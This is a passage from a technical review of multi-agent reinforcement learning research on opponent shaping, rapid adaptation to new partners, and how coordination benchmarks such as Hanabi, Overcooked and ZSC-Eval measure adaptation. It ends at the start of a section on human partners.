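$$\mathbb{E} \left[ \sum_{t=0}^{T} R(\phi_t, \psi_t) \right], \qquad \phi_{t+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \phi_t, \psi_t), \qquad \psi_{t+1} = f(\phi_t, \psi_t).$$

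The function $f$ is the partner's learning rule. M-FOS does not need access to $f$ or its gradients, because ordinary reinforcement learning can find policies that steer the partner's learning in a useful direction. In the small matrix games, however, M-FOS receives the partner's exact policy after every update, which a learner would not have when facing a stranger.

Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS over 100 updates in the prisoner's dilemma with three partners: a naive learner, which follows the gradient of its own return; LOLA, which looks one update ahead; and M-MAML, a simplified relative of Meta-MAPG.

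| Partner | M-FOS's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.67 | −1.86 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against the naive learner, M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until its partner has learned to cooperate, then alternates between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The naive learner's gradient steps always lag behind these changes, so it scores less than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting. Against a partner that computes its best response to each new policy, M-FOS learns something close to classic extortion and scores −0.71.

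M-FOS trained against each of these learning methods before the test, so these scores measure how well it exploits familiar kinds of learners, not new ones. The table reports only the better result from two ways of training the meta-policy. With a genetic algorithm, M-FOS exploited LOLA, but with PPO the two tied at about −1.

In Chicken, the first move was again decisive. LOLA tended to drive straight after a single update, and M-FOS, which started from a random policy, could only give way, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS could also choose its starting policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA −1.5. A crash scored −100, and two LOLA agents playing each other crashed so often that they averaged −85.96.

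Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS in a game where the agents used larger networks and M-FOS could observe only the effects of its partner's past actions. In this game, two players collect coins on a 3 × 3 grid. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. When M-FOS played with a PPO learner, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the learner scored −24.62. When two M-FOS agents played together, each scored 20.56.

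Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate when each began by training with naive learners and then met the other more and more often. Lu and colleagues consider it unstable to train the two together from the start. More generally, *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that training with naive learners commonly ends in exploitation, while training two shapers with each other leads to reciprocity.

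### When the partner learns from many games at once

A partner that learns by reinforcement usually plays a batch of games before each update. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that this detail can decide whether shaping works. Suppose the partner plays $B$ games in parallel, all against the learner. A single action in one of them changes the partner's next update only by about $1/B$, but the changed partner then appears in all $B$ games. Their method, COALA-PG, adds up these effects. If $G^b_{\text{now}}$ is what the learner still earns in the current episode of game $b$, and $G^{b'}_{\text{later}}$ what it earns in all later episodes of game $b'$, the gradient is

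$$\mathbb{E} \left[ \sum_{b=1}^{B} \sum_{l} \nabla \log \pi(a^b_l \mid h^b_l) \left( \frac{1}{B}\, G^b_{\text{now}} + \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b'=1}^{B} G^{b'}_{\text{later}} \right) \right],$$

where $l$ counts the steps across all episodes. The M-FOS rule lacks the factor $1/B$ on the first term. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, with $B = 16$, it therefore gives the current episode 16 times too much weight compared with later ones. An agent trained with it has little reason to give up points now to influence its partner.

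COALA-PG also needs only one network. Its policy takes as input the history of all episodes with the current partner, so it can detect in context that the partner is learning. Its inputs do not include the partner's weights or a label for whether the partner is naive or another COALA-PG agent.

The games had 20 episodes of ten rounds. COALA-PG agents trained only with naive learners first steered them towards cooperation and then exploited them near the end. Agents that used the same network with the M-FOS rule defected from the start. M-FOS had succeeded earlier in Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, and Meulemans and colleagues attribute the difference to the simple policies and exact returns used there.

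They then trained a group of four COALA-PG agents that met a naive learner three quarters of the time and each other otherwise. These agents cooperated with each other but still extorted the naive learners. Without the naive learners, they ended in mutual defection. Naive learners move the agents away from mutual defection because extorting them is more profitable than defecting. When two extortioners meet, they push each other towards cooperation, because neither gets much from a partner who also withholds cooperation.

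A second test used CleanUp-lite, a two-player game adapted from the Melting Pot suite. Apples grow on one side of a small grid, but only while the river on the other side is fairly clean. A player can clean, pick apples, or zap the other player, who then freezes for five steps. Two COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less than agents trained with the other methods. When paired with naive learners, COALA-PG agents left most of the cleaning to them. The naive learners would have taken too long to learn this game from scratch, so Meulemans and colleagues handled their starting policies differently.

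An unequal share can leave the partner better or worse off. The naive learners in CleanUp-lite earned more with COALA-PG than with agents trained by the other methods, even though they did more of the work. In Lu and colleagues' coin game, by contrast, a PPO learner got −24.62 with M-FOS and 4.25 with another PPO learner. Judged only by the return of the COALA-PG or M-FOS agent, both cases are successes.

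### Cooperation through mutual exploitability

The 2026 follow-up by Weis and colleagues needs no separate naive learners, because agents that adapt in context can already extort one another. They trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent. Five randomly drawn probabilities defined each fixed opponent, whose behaviour depended only on the previous round. The agents had to work out from play whom they were facing.

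The agents learned to cooperate when trained with either a standard reinforcement-learning method or a new one, in which a sequence model predicts how the game would continue after each action and favours actions with better predicted outcomes. To examine the process step by step, Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had trained only with fixed opponents and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first. When two such extortioners trained with each other, both became more cooperative.

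When Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start of each game whom they were playing, cooperation collapsed into mutual defection. An agent that has to infer its partner must stay responsive to everyone, including other learners, which lets those learners influence it. If it already knows its partner, it can adapt to the fixed opponents and defect against all learners.

Removing the fixed opponents also led to defection. For the new method, this result is harder to interpret because the change also removed pretraining on games between fixed opponents. All the experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, and the cooperating agents had trained in the same pool. They may share conventions about how to threaten and when to forgive, so their success is weak evidence that they would cooperate with agents from outside the pool.

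It is also unclear how stable this path to cooperation is outside training. It works because both sides can exploit each other and both keep learning. A deployed agent with fixed weights still adapts in context but no longer learns to resist new forms of pressure. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, the partner of such an agent learned to extort it.

### A project on quick and safe adaptation

The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Eugene Vinitsky at New York University $150,974 for 2024 to 2025 to fund "Quick and Safe Adaptation to New Teams", a project that addressed both sides of this problem. The plan was to create a population of varied, capable strategies that an agent could learn from a few interactions (the $k$-shot setting). The agent would favour strategies that are easy to learn and coordinate with, judged by their description length.

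Description length is the number of bits needed to write a strategy down. If an agent learns the answer to one yes-or-no question about its partner from each interaction, it can distinguish at most $2^k$ strategies after $k$ interactions. An agent that has to adapt quickly therefore needs a short list of likely conventions, and one way to choose that list is to prefer conventions with short descriptions. This resembles Loftin and Oliehoek's assumption that a partner uses the simplest of its best responses.

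A short strategy can be unsafe. "Always defect" takes fewer words than tit-for-tat, and a partner who never forgives a mistake is also easy to describe. A strategy's length also depends on the language used to describe it, so a convention that people find obvious may be long in the agent's terms. The project therefore needed a separate test of safety, and it planned to measure robustness to exploitative strategies and the ability to form stable coalitions with unknown partners.

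The test was *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a variant of the board game Diplomacy. In the original, players compete for territory, and one side's gain is another's loss. In the variant, they divide their resources between conquest and welfare at home, and the game ends after a fixed number of years. A player's score is its total welfare points, so there is no single winner and peace can benefit everyone. Unlike the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the game also lets an agent choose whom to work with.

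Current language models still have difficulty with games in which the players have separate interests. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defected in single-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning. However, a single round provides no history to adapt to, and defection is the only equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The result is therefore weak evidence of how these models would treat a partner they expect to meet again.

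Searches for Vinitsky's name and the project's title found no paper from the project, though one may exist under a different title. The foundation's list of grants, last updated on 22 July 2025, shows no outputs for it, but the foundation warns that recent ones may be missing. It therefore remains an open question whether a preference for short descriptions makes adaptation faster without making the agent easier to exploit.

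## How adaptation is measured

A learner's average score with new partners depends on both what it could already do when it met them and what it learned about them afterwards. Comparing how fast learners adapt requires separating these two effects, which can't be done with a single number.

### Adaptation regret

The most direct approach is to add up what the learner loses while it adapts. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* defines the adaptation regret of learner $i$ with a fixed partner $j$ over $T$ episodes as

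$$R_T(i,j) = T\, C_j^* - \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{ij}^t \right].$$

Here $C_{ij}^t$ is the score in episode $t$, and $C_j^*$ is a reference score for partner $j$, such as the highest score anyone could reach with it. Lower regret is better. Regret divided by $T$ is the reference score minus the learner's average score, so it has the same limitations as an average.

Suppose the reference score is 25. One learner always scores 15, while another scores 5 in each of the first five episodes and 25 from then on.

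| Episodes played | Regret if the score is always 15 | Regret if the score rises from 5 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 200 | 100 |

Two learners can both have a total regret of 100 after ten episodes, although only one of them has improved. Which learner looks better also depends on the number of episodes. A third learner whose regret per episode started at 25, fell steadily to 5 by the fifth episode and stayed there would also have a total regret of 100 after ten episodes.

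One could instead count only the points a learner gains above its first score. Over ten episodes, this gives 0 for the steady learner and 100 for the improving one, but it favors learners that start badly. A study therefore needs to report the whole curve, or at least the first score, the final score and the regret.

Even a perfect learner usually has some regret relative to one that knows its partner from the start, because it has to find out who its partner is. In the ten-round lever game, this regret is 0.8 for the best possible learner that sees its partner's pulls, 2 for the best possible learner that sees only its own reward, and 8 for a policy that ignores the history. We therefore can't tell whether a learner with a regret of 2 adapts perfectly or poorly unless we know what it could see.

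### Three reference scores

*Towards Few-shot Coordination* considers three choices for $C_j^*$: the maximum score in the game, the score of the best response to partner $j$, and the score partner $j$ gets with a copy of itself.

Measuring regret against the game's maximum score requires no extra work, but it counts the partner's weaknesses against the learner. If no learner can score more than 10 of 25 points per episode with a certain partner, one that plays perfectly with that partner still has a regret of 150 after ten episodes. A few such partners can account for most of the total regret.

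The best-response score avoids this, but it requires training a separate agent for every test partner. If training doesn't find the best response, the reference score is too low and regret is underestimated. The self-play score takes less compute but can be badly wrong. An Overcooked partner that only plates dishes scores nothing with a copy of itself, because neither cooks, yet it may do well with a partner that cooks. A learner that cooks for it would then have negative regret.

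The choice matters less when we only want to compare learners. For two learners $i$ and $k$ with the same partner,

$$R_T(i,j) - R_T(k,j) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( C_{kj}^t - C_{ij}^t \right) \right],$$

and the reference score has dropped out. If we take a plain average over partners, it can't change the ranking of the learners or the size of the gaps between them. It can change them if we use the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarter of the values, because the reference score affects which partners are discarded.

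In the Hanabi experiments, measuring regret against the self-play score instead of the maximum score hardly changed the average regret, because the partners scored about 24 of 25 points in self-play. The gap between the two scores would be larger with weaker partners.

### Strong partners that disagree

Regret also depends on the partners. The Hanabi benchmark asks that each partner can play well with somebody, and that the partners play differently from one another. It measures the strength of a set of $n$ partners as the average reference score divided by 25,

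$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_j \frac{C_j^*}{25},$$

and their diversity by how badly they play together:

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2 - n} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{C_{ij}}{25}.$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the cross-play score of partners $i$ and $j$. $D$ is 0 if they always score 25 together and 1 if they always score nothing. The benchmark has three sets of five partners.

| Set | Strength $S$ | Diversity $D$ | Average cross-play score |
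|---|---|---|---|
| Least diverse | 0.94 | 0.48 | 13.0 |
| Middle | 0.94 | 0.62 | 9.5 |
| Most diverse | 0.96 | 0.78 | 5.5 |

The last column follows from $D$. In all three sets, each partner plays very well with at least one agent, but the partners play poorly with each other, as a test of adaptation requires.

However, high diversity does not guarantee that a learner has to adapt. Five Overcooked partners that only plate dishes would have a diversity of 1, since no two of them ever deliver a soup, yet the same cook would suit them all. Measuring strength by self-play score would exclude these partners, because each scores nothing with a copy of itself, but measuring it by best-response score would include them. The gap $\Delta$ between a learner that knows its partner and the best compromise is zero for such a set, so it is a better check on whether adaptation can help. It also takes more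 computation, because it requires a best response to every partner and a compromise policy trained with all of them.

### The Hanabi experiment

The study tested five kinds of learner. Independent Q-learning (IQL) estimates the value of an agent's own actions and treats the other player as part of the environment. Value decomposition networks (VDN) learn the team's value as a sum of one value per agent. Two more learners combined these methods with other-play. The fifth used Off-Belief Learning (OBL), a leading method for zero-shot coordination. OBL trains an agent as if all earlier actions had come from a fixed random policy, which discourages private conventions because the agent learns to interpret a hint only by the information it reveals.

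The researchers picked one trained agent of each kind at random and trained it further with each partner, whose policy stayed fixed. All five learners used IQL's update rule during this phase, with the settings from their original training. The comparison therefore mainly tests the starting weights each method provides, and gives little evidence of how well the methods themselves would learn from a new partner. Each score is an average over 1,000 games.

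OBL eventually reached the highest score, partly because one of the partners was also an OBL agent. Early on, it had a higher average regret than IQL and VDN. In the two less diverse sets, OBL scored lower than the others after 20,000 episodes, but it had started much lower, so this is not evidence that it improved more slowly. The comparison is fairer in the most diverse set, where IQL and OBL started level. IQL was ahead after 20,000 episodes, and OBL was ahead after 200,000. According to the paper's abstract, IQL adapts as quickly as OBL "in most cases", but in the introduction this claim is limited to some partners.

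IQL and VDN also did better without other-play than with it. Training an agent to avoid arbitrary conventions can therefore help it coordinate with unfamiliar partners trained the same way, without helping it learn a partner's existing convention any faster.

The paper should be clearer about how long adaptation took. The figure is millions of samples in the abstract and millions of episodes in the results section, while the conclusion states only that no method adapted well in less than thousands of episodes. All of these are far more than a person would put up with.

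### Settings that change the result

The speed of adaptation also depended on ordinary training settings, which the researchers varied for an IQL learner with an OBL partner and for an OBL learner with an IQL partner.

The original settings use 80 threads with 80 games each, or 6,400 games at once. Thousands of episodes are therefore under way before the learner has finished its first few, so it could hardly have adapted within ten episodes, whatever its starting weights. Running fewer games in parallel gives more updates per step of play, and adaptation improved as the researchers reduced the number to about 20. It was worse with 5 or 10, possibly because the stored games became too similar.

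A smaller store of past games also helped. Storing about 50,000 episodes worked better than the original 100,000 for the IQL learner, and the smallest store tested seemed best for the OBL learner. A learning rate of 0.0001 worked better than the original 0.0000625, but much larger values slowed adaptation. Small batches worked well for the IQL learner, while batches of around 256 worked best for the OBL learner.

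These effects are a reason to be cautious about the ranking of the five learners, because all five adapted with settings chosen for their original training. Tuning the settings for a test partner also takes extra episodes with that partner. If a designer tries twenty settings, the regret of the best one counts only one twentieth of the episodes played.

None of the tuned agents came close to few-shot adaptation. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* acknowledges that none had been trained to adapt quickly, so the experiment doesn't test whether meta-learning would do better. The partners were also fixed, and the definitions of strength and diversity cover only two players. With three players, the learner's partner is a pair of agents, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the size of the pool.

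### High scores without adaptation

The Hanabi learners visibly improved, but many studies report only average scores with new partners. A high average can have explanations other than adaptation, and each requires a different control. The partner may be able to do the task alone. The learner may have a fixed policy that works with nearly everyone, such as stepping out of the way. Or the learner may get better at the game itself during the test, which would help it with any partner.

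| Possible explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The partner does the work | Replace the learner with a random player | The score hardly falls |
| A fixed policy suits everyone | Give the learner a history from another partner | The score stays the same |
| The learner gets better at the game | Let it practise with one partner, then test it with another | The improvement carries over |
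| There is little left to gain | Train a best response to the partner | The learner's first score is already close to it |

The random player and the best response together give a scale for each partner $p$:

$$\frac{J_p(\pi) - J_p(\text{random})}{J_p(\text{best response}) - J_p(\text{random})}.$$

A value of 0 means the learner $\pi$ does no better than random play, and a value of 1 means no policy could do better. If the denominator is close to zero, the score is uninformative about the learner, and the partner should be left out. This may be true of the utility-greedy partners in ICRL4AHT, which is one reason the flat curves there are hard to interpret.

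The simplest sign of adaptation is a rise in the score, measured as the average over the last few episodes minus the average over the first few. In the example above, with five episodes at each end, this late-minus-early gain is 0 for the steady learner and 20 for the improving one. The gain doesn't detect adaptation that happens within the first episode. If the partner is a person or another learning agent, the gain also includes any improvement by the partner.

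For a learner with a memory, such as CEC, one can erase the memory and see how much the score drops. A drop alone does not show that the memory held information about the partner, since the learner may have forgotten where the onions are. An exchange of histories is more specific. The learner first plays with partner $q$, and then continues with partner $p$ while its memory still holds the games with $q$. The benefit of knowing the right partner is

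$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[ J_p(\pi \mid h^p) \right] - \mathbb{E}_{p \neq q}\left[ J_p(\pi \mid h^q) \right],$$

where $h^p$ is a history with partner $p$. Both histories contain the same amount of play in the same kitchen, so what the learner knows about the task should largely cancel out.

In the round of the lever game after the learner has seen one pull, it scores 1 with the right history, 0 with another partner's history, and 1/5 on average with an empty memory. A policy that ignores its partner scores the same in all three cases. The difference between the right history and another partner's is largest right after the swap, because a good learner soon notices the change. If both partners require the same response, the difference is zero however well the learner can tell them apart.

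The same idea works for learners that adapt by gradient steps. One can fine-tune the learner with partner $q$, then test it with partner $p$. Any improvement that remains with $p$ is general skill. The Hanabi agents already played nearly perfectly with their own partners, so most of their improvement was probably specific to the new partner, but this test would have shown whether it was.

### Did the learner improve, or its partner?

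Luo and Li, in a preprint that has not been through peer review, split a team's gain between learner and partner by pairing old and new versions of the two agents. Let $J_{00}$ be the return of the untrained learner with the untrained partner and $J_{11}$ the return after both have trained. $J_{10}$ pairs the trained learner with the untrained partner, and $J_{01}$ does the opposite. Then

$$J_{11} - J_{00} = \underbrace{(J_{10} - J_{00})}_{\text{learner only}} + \underbrace{(J_{01} - J_{00})}_{\text{partner only}} + \underbrace{(J_{11} - J_{10} - J_{01} + J_{00})}_{\text{joint}}.$$

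In the short navigation experiment, the team gained 1.066 and the learner-only term was −0.119, so the other two terms add up to 1.185. With ten held-out partners, the learner's return changed by −0.036, which is too small to distinguish from no change. Both results indicate that almost nothing the learner had acquired was useful with other partners.

The learner-only term can be misleading on its own. Suppose two agents in the lever game start by pulling levers at random and end by always pulling the third. $J_{11}$ is 1 and the other three returns are 1/5, so the whole gain of 0.8 is joint and the learner-only term is zero. But it would be zero for any learner, because no learner can average more than 1/5 with a partner that pulls at random. Testing with competent held-out partners is a better way to measure how well what the learner has learned carries over to new partners.

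Luo and Li used such a bank of held-out partners in a flocking task, where one agent can shield the other from the wind. Two learning methods raised their own teams' returns by almost the same amount, 1.448 and 1.464, but their gains with the held-out partners were 0.799 and 0.254, a difference that team return alone would not have shown.

### Learned update rules

The method with the larger gain, Disco103, is a learned update rule. Most meta-learners in this field learn starting weights or a way of using memory. Here the outer loop trains the learning algorithm itself, a neural network that decides how the policy should change after each batch of experience. In Luo and Li's notation,

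$$(F_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) = U_\eta(F_t, z_t, D_t),$$

where $F_t$ is the learner's policy, $z_t$ the rule's internal state and $D_t$ the latest experience. The parameters $\eta$ stay fixed while the policy learns. Disco103 comes from single-agent games such as those on the Atari console. Luo and Li compared it with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent version of PPO designed by hand.

Luo and Li trained 12 teams with each method in a small Overcooked kitchen, then paired the learners with ten held-out partners. Four of the partners had trained by reinforcement learning, four imitated demonstrations, and two followed scripts that cover every stage of making and delivering a soup. The table shows average returns. The rows for untrained learners and for the eight unscripted partners are calculated from Luo and Li's figures.

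| Pairing | MAPPO | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained learner with its training partner | 18.49 | 2.81 |
| Trained learner with all ten held-out partners | 2.99 | 9.96 |
| Trained learner with the two scripted partners | 11.48 | 47.24 |
| Trained learner with the other eight partners | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Untrained learner with all ten held-out partners | 12.80 | 13.34 |
| Untrained learner with the two scripted partners | 63.46 | 64.01 |

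MAPPO's return falls from 18.49 with its training partner to 2.99 with strangers, while Disco103 scores 9.96 with the same strangers. Luo and Li call this a "Convention Rigidity Paradox" and conclude that Disco103, the learned rule, keeps the agent's behaviour flexible. They point out that when paired with strangers, MAPPO's agents spent 28% of the time colliding with their partners or blocking their way, compared with 13% for Disco103.

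The rest of the table suggests that Disco103 may score higher simply because it learned little and so gets in its partners' way less. Its whole advantage comes from the two scripted partners, which score about 64 with an untrained learner and so hardly need help. With the other eight partners, both methods score less than one point and MAPPO is slightly ahead. The share of episodes with at least one delivered soup is also nearly the same, at 11.7% for MAPPO and 11.5% for Disco103. Both learners did worse with the held-out partners after training than before it, and Disco103 had learned little even with its own partner.

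The experiment also does not measure adaptation to the held-out partners, because both agents' policies are frozen during the test. The scores measure how well a finished policy transfers. Testing Disco103 as a method of adaptation would require letting it keep updating the policy with each new partner and recording the learning curve, as in the Hanabi study.

The ranking of the two methods also changed with the length of training and the choice of measure. In navigation, Disco103 was well behind MAPPO after about 131,000 steps. After a million steps, it was slightly ahead in return gain with held-out partners, at 1.38 compared with 1.25. But all agents reached their goals in only 46% of Disco103's episodes with those partners, compared with 95% for MAPPO. Disco103's agents apparently learned to get close to their goals without reaching them, which increases the return but not the completion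 rate.

Luo and Li present their findings as five "laws". One is that Disco103 depends more on a partner that learns from their shared games as the physical forces between the agents grow stronger. To test this, they compared how much each method lost when its partner learned in a separate copy of the environment. The difference between Disco103 and MAPPO grew steadily from 0.48 to 0.84 over six strengths of wind shielding. But it was already 0.48 with no shielding, so most of it has another cause. The pattern also comes from a single simulated task, which is weak evidence for a law.

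The same study also tested a measurement that needs less training. It slightly changes the learner's behaviour for a short time, lets the partner learn from this, and records how strongly the partner's response affects the learner's own later updates. Disco103 showed a weaker effect than MAPPO in both flocking and navigation. The measurement did not help predict how well a learner would later do with held-out partners, which could have saved a great deal of training. Adding it to simple early measures, such as the current return, made forecasts of the final gain with these partners no more accurate. The measurement was also unreliable, with correlations between repeated measurements below 0.13 in three of four cases.

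Finally, Luo and Li trained the update rule further on multi-agent tasks, which is closer to meta-learning for new partners. In Overcooked, learners' return with the held-out partners rose by 0.21 when their rules had been trained with partners that learned separately, but fell by 0.36 when the rules had been trained with partners that learned from the shared games. Luo and Li count the 0.21 gain as a success, but the original rule, without any multi-agent training, produced a gain of 0.38 under the same conditions. The differences are within the noise, so there is no sign yet that the extra meta-training helped.

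## Which partners to test with

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues' self-play agents did far better with people than with agents from other training runs. Both tests use unfamiliar partners, but the scores depend on who those partners are, probably in part because a person can notice that a hint makes no sense and adjust.

Any test score is an average over the partners the experimenter chose. If partner $p$ makes up a share $q_p$ of the test, learner $\pi$ scores

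$$\sum_p q_p\, J_p(\pi).$$

If one learner scores 20 with scripted partners and 5 with people, and another scores 10 with both, the first has the higher average score only when more than a third of the test partners are scripted.

### Six kinds of test partner

| Test partner | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, new random seed | The method does not depend on the accidents of one training run | Agents from one method may share habits that nobody else has |
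| Agent from another method | The learner copes with habits its own method does not produce | Different methods may still arrive at similar strategies |
| Scripted agent | The learner copes with one known behaviour | Real partners may not behave like the script |
| Model of human play | The learner copes with typical human moves | A frozen model does not get to know the learner |
| Person | The team works with this group of people | The person may have done the adapting |
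| Language-model agent | The learner copes with a partner that can explain itself in words | The next version of the model may behave differently |

Partners trained from new seeds are easy to produce, and zero-shot coordination in the strict sense requires them. Partners from other methods are a harder test, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *ZSC-Eval* that such comparisons can be unfair, because the test partners may resemble those that one of the competing methods trained with. Scripted partners make failures easier to interpret because the designer knows what each partner is meant to do. In ICRL4AHT, for example, some scripted partners were designed to block the way.

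### Failures that have little to do with the partner

A low score with a new partner can come from narrow training rather than from different conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two bulbs, an odd-numbered one for one animal and an even-numbered one for the other. The second player sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The bulb's number always identifies the animal, so the players need no convention. Yet agents from ten self-play runs failed with each other, because each guesser had learned only the bulbs its own partner used. A guesser trained with a partner that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with the first player from every run.

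Gessler and colleagues suspected the same problem in the original Overcooked, where a plate on an unusual counter can leave an agent standing in a corner. To test this, they let ten agents play in all possible pairs and saved every tenth state. Each agent then continued training in self-play, starting its episodes from these states. They repeated the procedure ten times during training. No agent trained with another agent's policy. The table compares these agents with ten that trained by ordinary self-play for the same number of steps.

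| Kitchen | Ordinary, own partner | Ordinary, other runs | Saved states, own partner | Saved states, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already worked well with new partners. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the saved states more than doubled scores with new partners. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states caused most of the failures and that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

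There is strong evidence that unfamiliar states matter, but weaker evidence that they explain nearly all of the gap between agents' scores with their own partners and with strangers. That gap almost disappeared in Forced Coordination, but in Coordination Ring it only fell from 118 points to 71. All ten agents also drew their starting states from the same store, which came from games among the agents they would later meet. Practising from the same positions may have given them similar habits, which would also raise their scores with each other.

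This critique applies to many adaptation experiments because they used Overcooked. A learner that trains with many partners also sees many more states, so it may score higher with new partners without learning anything about them. The problem is less serious when partners want different things, as in PACE's kitchen with nine favourite recipes, because a learner that recognises every state still has to find out which dish its partner prefers.

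### Kitchens that require agreement during play

OvercookedV2 restricts the players' view, so the display showing the required recipe may be visible to only one of them. The players therefore depend on each other for information. Gessler and colleagues built three types of kitchen around this dependence, each in a simple and a larger version.

In the first type, the informed player can give up some reward to press a button that shows the other player the recipe, so two strangers can coordinate without a code agreed in advance. The second type has no such button, but both players find out whether a delivery was correct. The third type has neither, so the uninformed player has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner puts in the pot.

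The second type comes closest to a pure test of adaptation. Suppose there are two recipes, and the informed player leaves an object on the left counter for one and on the right counter for the other. A cook that is new to this partner cannot know which side means which recipe. If it cooks one and delivers it, the feedback reveals what that signal means and, by elimination, what the other means. From then on it can be right every time, as long as its partner sticks to the code. A cook that always reads the signals the same way would be wrong with half of all such partners, however long it played.

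Self-play agents scored between 145 and 194 with the partners they trained with in the first five kitchens below. Their average scores with agents from other runs of the same method were:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Self-play with saved states | Other-play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid button, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Paid button, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Delivery feedback, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
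| Delivery feedback, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Ingredients only, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Ingredients only, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

A score below zero means that the penalties outweighed the correct deliveries. Saved states helped little in the kitchens with delivery feedback, as expected if the real difficulty is agreeing on a code. But in the simple kitchen with ingredients only, they closed more than half of the gap, about the same share as in the old Counter Circuit, so at least one of the new kitchens still has some of the old problem.

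None of the four methods was designed to teach an agent to adapt, although Fictitious Co-Play trains with several partners and the networks had a memory. The test also pairs two agents that may both be rigid. Pairing a learner with a partner that always uses the same code would show more directly whether the learner can work out that code. Jing and colleagues' mostly flat curves in OvercookedV2 suggest the problem is still unsolved.

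### Choosing partners by the response they need

ZSC-Eval tackles the choice of partners itself. It first generates candidates that, like CooT's training partners, have preferences for particular events. If $r$ is the game's reward and $\phi$ records these events, a candidate with preferences $w$ maximises

$$r_w(s, \mathbf{a}) = r(s, \mathbf{a}) + w \cdot \phi(s, \mathbf{a}).$$

Limits on the size and number of the weights in $w$ keep the preferences from becoming too strange, and the original reward discourages sabotage. Each candidate trains with a second agent that receives only $r$ and learns an approximate best response.

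From these candidates, ZSC-Eval selects a group that calls for different responses. It counts how often each event occurs in the play of best response $i$, writes the counts as a vector $\theta_i$, and looks for the group with the largest determinant of the matrix

$$K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j .$$

For two vectors of length 1, this determinant is $1 - (\theta_1 \cdot \theta_2)^2$. It is 0 if the two best responses behave identically and 1 if they have no events in common. The test would therefore not fill up with partners that only plate dishes and all need the same cook, however different they looked. ZSC-Eval also adds earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners.

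The learner's score with each partner is its return divided by the best response's return. Wang and colleagues then average the middle half of these ratios. This stops partners with high returns from dominating the result, but it measures how well the learner plays overall rather than how much it adapts.

To check the test, they ranked five training methods by how well the resulting agents performed with human players, and compared this ranking with three others. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

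| Test partners | Correlation in Coordination Ring | Correlation in Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Model of human play | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With only five methods, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so the differences in Coordination Ring mean little. The result of testing with self-play partners in Counter Circuit is more worrying. Every test ranked the self-play method last, which raises all the correlations. Without that method, the correlation between the self-play test and the human ranking drops from 0.10 to −0.80, so this common test put the other four methods in nearly the reverse of the order found with people.

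ZSC-Eval also found that Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages hardly distinguish between methods, while kitchens with several recipes distinguish between them much better. Relative to the best response, existing methods did worse with skilled partners than with mediocre ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the methods' training populations contain too few kinds of expert.

ZSC-Eval is biased towards HSP, one of the methods it ranks, because HSP's training partners, like ZSC-Eval's test partners, have hidden preferences for events. CooT would have the same advantage. HSP came first in Counter Circuit with both ZSC-Eval's partners and people, but in Coordination Ring it came second with ZSC-Eval's partners and third with people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that designers have to choose the events by hand and may miss what matters to real partners.

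### Models of human play

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat exactly. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces human proxies, which are stand-ins for human Hanabi players trained on a large collection of human games. Anyone can test an agent with the proxies in two- or three-player games, but the organisers keep the proxies on their own server. They published only 3,079 of the human games, to encourage methods that learn from little data.

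A proxy plays the same way in every test, which makes results comparable. But the correlation of 0.60 in Counter Circuit shows that a model of people can rank methods differently than people do. A frozen proxy also cannot come to trust the learner or learn its habits over several games, as a person might. Such a test can show that a learner fits existing human conventions, but not that a person and the learner would develop new ones together.

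### People

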